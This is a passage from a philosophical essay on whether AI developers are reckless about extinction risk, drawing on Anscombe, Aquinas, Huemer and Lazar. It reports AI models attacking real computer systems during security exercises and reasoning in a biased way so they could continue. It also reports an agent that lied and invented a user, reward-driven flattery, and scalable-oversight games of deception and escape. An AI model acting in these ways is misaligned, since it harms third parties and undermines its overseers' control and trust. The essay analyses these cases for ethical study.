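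The wording made little difference. AI Impacts tried four versions, and its *FAQ* reports a median of 10 per cent for one of them and 5 per cent for the others. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had a more basic objection. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined to take part because he thought that asking about extinction in this way promoted the idea that AI threatened human survival. Most of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited did not answer, and those who did may have been more worried than the rest. Such self-selection can change the result a great deal. Before a public event at Harvard on the dangers of AI, the audience's average answer to a similar question was 50.5 per cent.

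The question also combined extinction with permanent loss of power, so a researcher could have answered 5 per cent while thinking it very unlikely that AI would kill everyone.

AI has advanced considerably since 2023, and researchers' opinions seem to have changed too. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This shows that unease is common, but a researcher might favour a slowdown out of concern about unemployment or fraud without expecting anything worse.

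### What the estimates prove

These figures are personal judgements rather than measurements. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20 per cent, but also said that such numbers "are all just gut feelings". In September 2026 he called a 10 per cent risk of extinction "not unreasonable", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50 per cent. The estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from less than 0.01 per cent, from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, from Roman Yampolskiy. The estimates differ partly because people mean different things by catastrophe, but people who agreed on the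 definition could still disagree because there are no past cases to count.

So the estimates are much better evidence of what developers know than of the true chance of extinction. They do not establish that this chance is 10 per cent, or even 1 per cent, but recklessness depends on that knowledge, not on the true chance. Suppose a landlord believes there is a one-in-ten chance that a boiler will explode, and lets the flat to a family anyway because repairs are expensive. If an engineer later finds that the boiler was sound, the family was never in danger, but the landlord was still reckless.

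In November 2026 campaigners accused Anthropic of recklessness in a Future of Life Institute statement, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and so on. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by people who work for the leading companies, had already acknowledged a "real risk" that capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. This is evidence that people at these companies are aware of the risk, but it does not show that the risk is unjustified, which recklessness also requires.

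A person can foresee a kind of harm without being able to predict how it will happen. Someone who lights a bonfire in a dry forest does not know which way the flames will go, and his uncertainty is a reason not to light it. The same reasoning applies to a developer who says that nobody can foresee what recursive self-improvement will do, even if, as Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, we do not even have clear frameworks for thinking about its likely outcomes.

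In paragraph 98 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV wrote that the designers of AI systems understand little about them. This does not excuse the designers, because they know that they do not understand their systems. We usually blame people less for what they did not understand, but a chemist who sold a medicine without knowing what it did to the liver could not use the liver's complexity as a defense.

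### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In September 2026, it became harder for AI developers to dismiss warnings about AI systems doing serious harm on their own as mostly speculation. That month, Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which its own models had broken into real organisations' computer systems. During security exercises, the models had been told to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target, and that they had no internet access. A configuration error had given them access, and they attacked real systems.

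In July the company called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models regularly described the internet as a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It then attributed their behaviour to recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

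Anthropic's researchers tested this by re-running the models from points in the incidents and changing the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change the behaviour of the model in the most serious case, which stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Separate copies of the same model were much more likely to identify a real system when the researchers showed them the results of individual actions without the history of the task. Another model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but this may have been luck, because it kept going in most of the re-runs.

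We can infer little about extinction from these findings. Each incident involved a single copy of a model working on the exercise it had been given, and Anthropic found no sign that any of them had goals beyond that exercise or tried to evade oversight. Field reports a more worrying case from Christiano's lecture, though it is still very far from killing everyone. In testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, an AI agent lied to a software maintainer and invented a user to support its request.

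The incidents change what Anthropic knows. It admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and it could not find a single root cause. In a later simulation of the most serious case, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 80 per cent for the model involved. Before the incidents, connecting such a model to the internet by mistake might have been only negligent. If Anthropic failed to guard against the same mistake now, the charge would be recklessness, because it has studied the danger and published the results.

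### Whether a system's goals belong to its makers

An AI system could deliberately kill people without any person having intended the deaths. A person intends only what is part of their plan, and a system can acquire a goal that its makers never planned. In training from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to earn higher ratings, hoping that this will make it helpful. But the training rewards high ratings, which a model can also earn by flattering people or hiding its mistakes. Hinton and Christiano both made this point in Toronto. A model trained in this way could end up pursuing something that no engineer chose or wanted.

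The same is true of other agents that people train. If a woman trains a guard dog to bark at strangers and it kills the postman, the attack was the dog's aim, not hers. She may still be seriously at fault, for example if the dog had bitten people before and she left the gate open. But she would have intended the killing only if she had trained the dog to kill or let it out so that it would attack.

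A harder case between these is a gang leader who tells his men to get the money and not to tell him how. He has not chosen murder, but he has agreed in advance to whatever they do. A company that told a capable system to increase its profits by any means, knowing the system might kill to do so, would be in much the same position. Developers of a misaligned system normally have not agreed to what it does, and would stop it if they could. In the four incidents, Anthropic did not specify in its instructions which systems the models were allowed to attack. The drafting was careless, but nobody at the company had decided that attacking strangers was acceptable.

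Altman described an unintended extinction in a 2015 essay, some months before he helped found OpenAI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage in which he thought it more likely that an AI would not care much about us either way, but would wipe us out "in an effort to accomplish some other goal". The passage contains no hint of an intention to kill, but it is good evidence that Altman foresaw the danger.

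### People who would welcome a successor

Some writers would be content for machines to take humanity's place. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" and expected them to supersede us. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has argued that AI will inevitably succeed us and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. Neither proposed killing anyone. A succession could in principle be peaceful, if people gradually had fewer children and left more of the world to machines. That would still be wrong on Riedener's reading of Aquinas, because humanity as a whole has a duty to continue, but it would not be murder.

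A person can also expect AI to replace humanity without welcoming it. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, Hinton has guessed that AI systems "will take over" and that humanity is "just a passing stage" in the evolution of intelligence, but he added that he hoped he was wrong.

Whether a developer who looks forward to replacement also intends it depends on what he would do if he learned that his system could never displace anybody. If he would carry on because he is mainly interested in the revenue, he hopes for replacement but it is not part of his plan. If he would redesign the system until it could displace us, he intends replacement. And if his plan requires people to die because they will not make way, he intends their deaths, and Anscombe's verdict on Hiroshima applies fully to him. Even the developer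 who only hopes for replacement is dangerous to put in charge of safety because, like the arsonist who does not care whether anyone is in the house, he has little reason to check whether people will be harmed.

Such people seem rare among those who run AI companies, and most of the public statements above express fear of human extinction. But a board or regulator can reasonably ask what a developer thinks about human extinction, since his opinion affects how seriously he will take precautions.

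### Deliberate misuse

The premise that nobody intends the harm is false when criminals, terrorists or governments use AI to kill. In the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026), Hinton names three kinds of harm from AI, the first being "bad actors using it to do bad things". The Vatican's 2025 note treats malicious misuse as the more pressing danger. Ortutay reports that Anthropic warned investors that bad actors might use AI models to build deadly weapons.

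If a terrorist uses a model to design a disease and releases it in a city, the company that supplied the model does not share his murderous intention, so its cooperation is material. But the company foresees this kind of harm more clearly than an AI takeover, because people have used poisons, explosives and diseases against one another for centuries, and nobody has yet seen an AI system seize control of a country. A company with millions of customers can be fairly sure that a few want to hurt people. It therefore cannot dismiss misuse as speculation, and it needs a strong reason to release a model that gives would-be mass murderers help they could not get elsewhere.

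A company would be more complicit in the killing if it knowingly worked for the killer. Engineers who adapted a system to help a government pick out civilians for extermination would be choosing deaths as part of their work, even if they saw it as an interesting problem in image recognition.

### Sceptics of the nuclear comparison

Don Howard, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, thinks that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is neither valid nor helpful. In *AI vs The Bomb*, his 2023 response to the statement on extinction, he argued that we know exactly how nuclear weapons could kill us, through blast, radiation and nuclear winter, but have no scientific basis for predicting that AI could. He also warned of an "apocalyptic fallacy", in which people treat a possible disaster as infinitely bad, so that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else and they can't compare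 the options sensibly.

The warning is sound for anyone who thinks the mere mention of extinction should end the discussion, but it doesn't apply to an estimate that puts a finite number of lives at a stated risk. Howard's contrast between the two dangers is less well supported. He thought it was rock-solid science that a nuclear war would destroy nearly all higher plant and animal life, but the National Academies committee that reviewed the question in 2025 would not predict the outcome of any war. Even if science gives no reason to expect extinction from AI, that doesn't rule it out. There was also much less evidence in 2023 than there is now of AI systems doing serious harm that nobody had asked for.

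Howard also observed that the physicists who built the atomic bomb were trying to stop Hitler from getting it first, but said there was "no urgent moral purpose" for building artificial general intelligence. This is an objection to the comparison, but it hardly helps the companies, because they have a worse excuse than the physicists had if he is right about their purpose and wrong about the danger. Bostrom would reply that the purpose is urgent enough because 170,000 people die each day.

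Finally, Howard suspected that some of the executives who warned of catastrophe were insincere and enjoyed being compared with Oppenheimer. If so, their warnings are poor evidence that they foresaw it. That might make them less guilty of recklessness, but it would also mean they frightened the public about human extinction for publicity. Insincerity is a less plausible explanation of the researchers' warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that a colleague of Hubinger's had resigned over similar concerns, and people do not usually give up a job at a successful company to make it look important.

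*Today’s AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war, because it disrupts global systems through complex and uncertain chains of effects. Its examples, such as disinformation and political polarisation, are already happening. The essay also warns that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race.

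Nuclear winter seems a better comparison than Hiroshima for the moral question, because nobody intends the famine it would cause, just as nobody designs a social media feed to make democracy unworkable. But a nuclear winter would follow from an attack, while the equivalent in AI could follow from thousands of lawful business decisions. The AI equivalent would also arrive slowly, which would give people more time to notice and correct their mistakes but make it harder to say when anyone knew enough to be reckless.

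Someone could also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If that is right, the care a developer owes the public should focus less on stopping a sudden takeover than Christiano asks, and more on helping hospitals, banks and governments withstand failures, though a developer who did neither would still have no excuse.

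### Whether an honest sceptic can be reckless

Under the Model Penal Code, a developer who sincerely sees no risk cannot be reckless, but Anscombe would ask how he came to that opinion. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning in Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he began to worry about extinction in 2012 and hoped to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, but found that hardly anyone had thought about it. He said the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field, and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Hinton has admitted that he and his colleagues assumed for most of their careers that machines cleverer than people would be a good thing. Someone who shared that assumption in 2012 may not have been much to blame, but it would be harder to excuse now that Hinton has publicly abandoned it.

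Dietterich and Howard, by contrast, examined the case for alarm and gave reasons for rejecting it. A developer who has done the same may be wrong, but he has not ignored the question. He also doesn't have to accept the majority opinion, since researchers with the same training and friends can all make the same mistake.

But he has to be very confident. Suppose he puts the chance of extinction below 0.01 per cent, as LeCun reportedly does, while colleagues he respects put it at 10 per cent. If he thinks there is one chance in a hundred that they are right, his estimate should be at least a hundredth of 10 per cent, which is 0.1 per cent, or ten times the figure he gave. To stay below 0.01 per cent, he must be more than 99.9 per cent sure that they are mistaken. An astronomer can justifiably be that sure about next year's eclipses, but it is difficult to see how anyone could be about a machine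 that nobody has built yet.

Most sceptics in the industry probably believe something weaker, that the danger is real but small and remote. A sceptic of this kind is still aware of a risk, so he can be reckless if the risk is large enough and his reason for taking it is poor.

A sincere sceptic may also be fooling himself. Anthropic found that its model misread the evidence in a way that let it finish its task, and that copies of the model with no task to finish read the evidence better. People with a product to launch have the same weakness. A manager whose fortune depends on the system being safe should expect to find the arguments for its safety more convincing than they are. The best remedy is to give the evidence to somebody who gains nothing from the launch. Anthropic did this after the incidents, when it agreed to let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, read its transcripts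 and question its employees.

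## Whether a strict prohibition can cover a risk

A developer and his critics could agree that a new system had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether he may build it. Anscombe held that nobody may choose to kill the innocent, however much good it would do. But almost everything people do has some chance of killing somebody. A plumber driving to work may hit a child, and the boiler he fits may leak. Anyone who wants to apply a rule as strict as Anscombe's to AI has to explain how it covers a mere chance of killing.

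### Three ways to apply an absolute rule to a chance

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagined a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. You can save them only by shooting him, but you cannot tell whether he means to kill them or has not noticed them. If he means to kill them, he is a murderer and you may shoot. If he has not noticed them, he is innocent, and someone who believes it is always wrong to kill the innocent may have to let the ten die.

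Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argued that the difficulty affects every theory on which some reasons outweigh any quantity of others. One of his examples is Cardinal Newman's view that a single venial sin is worse than any amount of worldly suffering. Huemer considered three ways of dealing with a chance of breaking a strict rule and objected to all of them.

A rule against doing anything that has any chance of violating a prohibition would forbid nearly every action, because there is almost always some chance. For example, a person who had to avoid any risk of breaking a promise could not do anything, since whatever she does today might break a promise she made years ago and has forgotten. If the rule were about killing, a developer could not release a spelling checker, and his critics could not drive a car.

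One option is to apply the rule only when someone is certain that an act would break it. That would make the rule useless, because people are hardly ever certain. A company that was 99 per cent sure its system would kill everyone would be free to weigh that risk against the benefits.

The remaining possibility is a limit. If the chance is below, say, 5 per cent, you may consider the benefits, but above that you may not act, whatever the benefits. Most people would probably treat the skier case this way, and it is the obvious way to regulate AI.

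### When permitted risks add up

Now suppose two skiers on different slopes are each threatening ten people, and you are 96 per cent sure that each of them is a murderer. The chance that a particular skier is innocent is 4 per cent, so you may shoot either one. But the chance that both are guilty is only 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16 per cent. If you shoot both, there is a 7.84 per cent chance that you kill at least one innocent person, which is over the limit, so you may not shoot both.

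Huemer thinks this breaks a principle that is hard to give up. If you may do each of two things whether or not you do the other, then you may do both. The principle does not cover a bomb that is safe if you cut the red wire or the blue wire but explodes if you cut both, because once you have cut one wire it is wrong to cut the other. The skiers are different because shooting one does not affect the other.

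A natural answer is to apply the limit to everything a person does instead of to each act, so that the first shot uses up most of the person's allowance. Huemer replies with the example of criminal courts. Suppose a court's judges convict only when the chance of innocence is 0.005 per cent, a thousandth of the limit. After 1,026 convictions, the chance that they have punished at least one innocent person is above 5 per cent, and they would have to stop. If each juror had a separate allowance, the proof needed to convict a defendant might depend on which trials the jurors had sat on before.

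This objection is less damaging for AI than for courts. A country cannot do without trials, but it could manage with fewer new AI systems, and a government could divide a total allowance among the companies that build them. It would have to count the total, because small risks repeated often become large. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives the chance of still being in control after *n* systems as (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the probability that each new system escapes human control for good. If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance falls below a half at the 69th system, which would take 69 years at one system a year but less than six years at one a month. The formula assumes that every system is equally dangerous, which is unlikely because developers learn from experience and the systems become more capable.

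Engineers already work with limits of this kind. According to Engels and colleagues, American regulators want the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in ten thousand per year. A hundred reactors at that limit would have one damaged core a century on average. Nobody believes that slightly exceeding the limit turns an innocent risk into murder. The regulators had to set a limit somewhere and chose a reasonable one, as a council does with a speed limit. A government could set a similar limit for AI and enforce it without exceptions, but the limit would be a strict regulation, not an absolute moral prohibition.

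Some philosophers would ignore chances that are small enough. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, observes that this solves many stubborn problems and lets absolute moral theories give people enough guidance when they face risks. But under this approach, an AI company could divide a hazardous project into a hundred steps, each with a risk small enough to ignore.

### Replies from defenders of strict duties

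A follower of Anscombe can reply that the absolute rule was always about intention. People usually know what they intend, so they can avoid ever intending to kill an innocent person and still drive and build roads. Huemer objects that people may have intentions they are unaware of, and that even someone who knows he means to kill may not know whether his victim is innocent. A terror bomber could also say that he never aimed at the innocent as such, since his plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. Huemer expects defenders to answer that attacking people whom one has good reason to believe innocent is enough to break the rule. They then have to say how likely it must be that the victims are innocent, which brings back the problem of applying an absolute rule to a risk.

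The dilemma returns for the skier but hardly for Hiroshima, since the Americans knew that most people in the city were not fighting. It therefore leaves the ban on bombing cities largely intact. The case of an AI developer is less clear, because the reply places him outside the absolute rule altogether and so doesn't settle how much risk he may take. Someone who wants an equally strict ban on endangering humanity still has to say how much danger is too much.

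The philosophers Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defend a limit by basing it on what each individual can object to. If you shoot both skiers, each can object that you took a 4 per cent chance of killing him while he was innocent. Nobody can object to the combined 7.84 per cent chance of killing at least one innocent person, because no single person was exposed to it.

Huemer tested a rule that limits the risk to each person with the example of a soldier who can end a war in several ways. The soldier could shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent. Or he could let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the limit is 10 per cent per person, he may not shoot the brother, but he may destroy a city, because each inhabitant has only a one-in-ten chance of dying. This absurd result shows that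 a limit on each person's risk cannot be the only rule.

For AI, however, basing the limit on individuals makes it stricter. If two companies each take a 4 per cent chance of killing everyone, they endanger the same people, so everyone alive can object to a combined risk of 7.84 per cent. Huemer mentions that the reply fails when two acts endanger the same person, and says that such cases may seem less troubling because they are rarer. Any two acts that risk extinction, though, endanger the same people. But the rule ignores how many people are in danger, so a company that risks one hermit's life would face the same limit as one that risks everyone's.

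Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, suggests that the wrong comes in degrees. He imagines Allie, a demolition worker who blows up a building and kills Bruce, who is trapped inside. In one version, workers have checked the building, and the chance that anyone is there is 1 per cent. In another, Allie hears a voice that might be a television, and the chance is 80 per cent. Lazar argues that killing Bruce is worse in the second version, not just more blameworthy, because Allie shows him more disrespect and makes his survival depend more on luck.

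He measures the disrespect by what Allie's choice implies about the value of a life. If she goes ahead with the demolition at an 80 per cent risk of killing an innocent person, she treats avoiding that death as worth at most 1.25 times the profit. At a 1 per cent risk, the limit is a hundred times the profit. By the same arithmetic, the managers who accept a one-in-fifty chance of extinction treat the survival of everyone alive as worth at most fifty times what they hope to gain. Valuing survival this way is disrespectful if they hope for revenue, but less clearly so if they hope to cure most diseases.

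Lazar also thinks that Allie wrongs nobody if the building is empty and nobody had any prospect of being in it. This exception cannot cover an AI company, because an AI catastrophe would kill everyone and the only doubt is whether it will happen. Lazar accepts that ordinary life would be impossible if people could not impose small risks on one another, as drivers do. But he says this gives nobody a right to run significant risks of killing others. Driving is also roughly reciprocal, while AI development is not, since a laboratory in California may impose a far greater risk on a farmer in Malawi than he imposes on it.

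None of this establishes exactly where a company should stop. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar says that philosophers who believe in strict duties have offered "no systematic account" of how to decide under doubt. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum looks for an alternative to combining such duties with probabilities. The *Catechism* suggests one way this could work. It has one rule about killing and a separate rule about exposing people to mortal danger, which allows an exception for a grave reason.

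### Aquinas on rare consequences

Aquinas had no theory of probability, but he asked whether an act's consequences make it better or worse (*Summa Theologiae* I-II, 20.5). He answered that they do if the agent foresees them. In his view, unforeseen consequences also count if they usually follow from that kind of act, but not if they follow by accident and rarely.

Riedener thinks that by "foreseen" Aquinas meant known with certainty. If so, a developer who merely fears extinction does not foresee it, and if extinction is also unlikely, it would not count against him at all. Riedener says this cannot be right, because throwing stones off a cliff would be wrong even if it killed a passer-by only 5 per cent of the time. Riedener would therefore interpret Aquinas using expected value, which multiplies how bad a result is by how likely it is.

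Aquinas's account may need less revision than this. In the same article he explains that a man shows a more disordered will if he realises that many evils may follow from his act and does it anyway. He can realise this without being certain that they will follow. On this reading, the exemption for rare results protects only a stone-thrower who never thought of the people below, and even he has failed to take due care if he should have thought of them. It does not protect a developer who has signed a public warning about extinction, because that developer has certainly thought of the risk.

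But Aquinas did not explain how much a feared evil counts if it is unlikely. His contrast between usual and rare results resembles a recent proposal about what risk is. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, the philosopher Martin Smith (2024) distinguishes how probable a harm is from how far things would have to depart from normal for it to happen. An outcome can be improbable without being abnormal. If you hold one of a million lottery tickets, winning is very improbable but would need no special explanation, because some ticket has to win, whereas a lift with three working brakes could fall only if something went badly wrong.

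This helps with the case of the soldier and his computer. Each city will probably survive, but its destruction would be a normal result of what he did, so its inhabitants have a serious complaint. It also suggests asking whether something unusual would have to happen before an AI caused a disaster, as well as how likely the disaster is. If a system had several well-understood safeguards, all of them would have to fail before it killed anyone. If its makers did not know why it behaved well, they might think disaster unlikely, but they could not say that anything unusual would have to happen first.

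### The hunter and the safer course

Catholic moralists agreed that a hunter who sees something move in the bushes must not shoot if he cannot tell whether it is a man or a deer. Lamech, in Aquinas's example, thought he was killing an animal, but this hunter knows that he is in doubt. He must follow the safer course, the one that avoids the danger of killing an innocent person. He does not need to work out whether the chance is one in three or one in thirty.

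This is the closest the tradition comes to strictly prohibiting a risk. John Paul II argued similarly in the encyclical *Evangelium vitae* (1995) that the mere probability that an embryo is a person would be enough to rule out killing it.

The moralists thought a hunter should hold his fire only if he has an actual reason to doubt that his target is an animal. If he clearly sees antlers and four legs, the bare possibility that it is a man in costume need not stop him. This is a sensible answer to Huemer's complaint that an absolute rule would forbid everything, but it does not solve the problem that small risks add up. Even if hunters each check carefully before firing, over enough seasons they will still shoot somebody.

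In the seventeenth century, theologians argued about a different kind of doubt, over whether a moral law applied at all. Some, called probabilists, let a person act on a respectable opinion that he was free, even if the opposite opinion had better support. Their strictest opponents said he must always obey the possible law, and that not even the most probable opinion could excuse him. Anyone who followed this position would have had to obey every rule that might exist, and Rome condemned it in December 1690, under Pope Alexander VIII. The decree does not excuse a careless hunter, though, and the probabilists themselves generally insisted on the safer course when somebody else's life was at stake.

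Like the hunter, an AI company has a real reason for doubt, since its own researchers have warned it, and it can check again before acting. But the hunter would be shooting at the thing he fears is a man, whereas the company is not aiming at anyone. Lazar thinks this kind of difference matters. In his view, the wrong of an act that might kill somebody grows roughly in proportion to the chance of death, but when someone intends to kill a particular person who may be innocent, the wrong grows faster and faster as innocence becomes more likely.

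A hunter who only wants venison can also go home without hurting anybody. If he thought the shape was a wolf about to attack a child, waiting would be dangerous too, and the rule would not tell him which course was safer. Developers who point to patients waiting for medicines say that delay is dangerous in their case as well. That may be true if the alternative is never to build the system, but if it is another month of tests, they are much more like the hunter who wants venison.

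### Whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Physicists faced a question like this in 1942, when a small group met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the bomb might make the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. This would release energy, which would heat more air and spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical division, recalls Teller's idea in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, who was soon to direct the laboratory at Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to consult his superior, Arthur Compton.

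Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He said in a 1982 interview, quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, that he had not believed in it "from the first minute". A nuclear fire keeps burning only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. Very hot air loses energy quickly because its electrons radiate energy that the surrounding air is too transparent to trap. Teller and two colleagues explained this in a 1946 report. Wherever they were unsure of the physics, they chose the most dangerous assumption, and the losses still always exceeded the gains. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and they had few experiments to support it.

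The public heard about this in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her report that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. According to Buck, he also said that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending mankind. The two remarks do not fit together well, because someone who would rather be a slave than run that chance should refuse at any probability, not only above three in a million.

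There are good reasons to doubt that Compton ever set such a limit. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. When a radiation physicist repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. The number has also changed in retelling. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, while Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, print three in a hundred thousand, which is ninety times higher. Three in a million is safer to use as an example of a limit that someone might set than as evidence that the Manhattan Project had one.

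If Bethe was right, the physicists concluded from forces they understood well that there was no chance of killing everyone, rather than deciding that a small chance was acceptable. That justifies going ahead much better than any risk threshold could, and no AI company can yet offer a similar justification.

Even so, a calculation can contain a mistake. Suppose one in a thousand calculations of this difficulty is seriously wrong, and that if this one is wrong, the chance that the air would burn is one in a hundred. The chance of disaster is then one in a hundred thousand, more than three times the limit Buck reported, even though the calculation showed no danger. Before an underwater test in 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote that to an outsider the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. Bridgman acknowledged that he was not an expert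 in nuclear physics, but he was right that experts who ask the world to rely on their calculations should expect others to check them.

### A Compton constant for AI

Engels and colleagues, including the physicist Max Tegmark, proposed the term "Compton constant" for the probability that humanity will lose control of superintelligent AI. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports Tegmark's view that companies building superintelligence should have to calculate this probability, because "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". Tegmark himself put it at 90 per cent.

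The 2025 paper also shows how such a calculation might begin. One plan for controlling very capable systems is to have a trusted AI supervise a slightly more capable one, which then supervises the next, and so on. The researchers tested single steps of this plan by having language models play games in which one tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it. They then estimated how often a whole chain of supervision would succeed if the final system were 400 points stronger than the first supervisor on a chess-style rating. With that gap, the weaker player would normally win about one game in eleven.

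| Game | Estimated success of supervision |
|---|---|
| Debate, where a judge must decide which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia, where players must find a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The models were playing roles, and the researchers point out that inventing an escape plan in a story is very different from carrying one out, so the table does not show that humanity has a nine-in-ten chance of losing control. They offer their method as a first step that others could repeat with more realistic tests.

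The name "constant" is also misleading. The chance of losing control of an AI system depends on how carefully people build it and how long they wait, whereas the temperature at which nitrogen burns is fixed. This is an advantage for a regulator, because a company that failed to meet the limit could try again with better safeguards. If Bethe had calculated that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, nobody could have changed the air to make it safe.

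### What expected deaths leave out

Multiplying a risk of extinction by the world's eight billion people gives the average number of deaths it would cause.

| Chance of killing everyone | Average deaths |
|---|---|
| One in three million (Horgan's figure) | about 2,700 |
| Three in a million (Buck's figure) | 24,000 |
| Three in a hundred thousand (the figure in Engels and colleagues) | 240,000 |
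| 1 per cent | 80 million |

Eighty million is about the number of people who died in the Second World War, and a 1 per cent risk is more than three thousand times the limit Buck reported. These comparisons help because 1 per cent sounds small. But there are several reasons not to decide the matter by these averages.

Two acts can cause the same number of deaths on average and still be very different. A manufacturer might open a factory knowing that its fumes will kill 24,000 people, while a physicist takes a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The average death toll is the same, but the physicist will almost certainly kill nobody, and he exposes each person to less danger than most of them face on the roads in a year. Most of us would think the manufacturer far worse. Lazar's account supports this, because the manufacturer goes ahead even though he is sure that innocent people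 will die.

Someone else could reasonably think the physicist is worse. If the factory kills 24,000 people, their families and their country survive them. Extinction would also end every project that people hoped others would continue, and, on Riedener's reading of Aquinas, it would destroy the most valuable part of the physical world. If so, the average understates what the physicist is risking, and no one has a convincing way to estimate by how much.

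Averaging also turns a prohibition into a reason that other reasons can outweigh. Huemer accepts this and recommends giving up absolute rules. On his view, even a very strong reason has finite weight, and a chance of acting against it counts in proportion to that chance. If you thought it wrong to kill an innocent person to save fewer than a thousand others, you would think it wrong to take a 1 per cent chance of killing one to save fewer than ten. This view avoids the puzzle about the skiers because it sets no limit that their risks could cross. But it also implies that killing an innocent person is right if enough lives depend on it, which is what Truman's defenders said about Hiroshima.

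Anscombe's followers need not go as far as Huemer. They can keep the absolute rule against choosing to kill and still weigh probabilities and numbers when judging how much danger people may create as a side effect. Even then, they need not accept that a large enough benefit always justifies the danger. They could also ask who bears it, whether the company could have reduced it, and whether anyone outside the company has checked the estimate. Outside checks are especially important when the estimated risk is very small. To justify a claim that its system had only a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, a company would need to know far more about that system than anyone now knows about any advanced AI.
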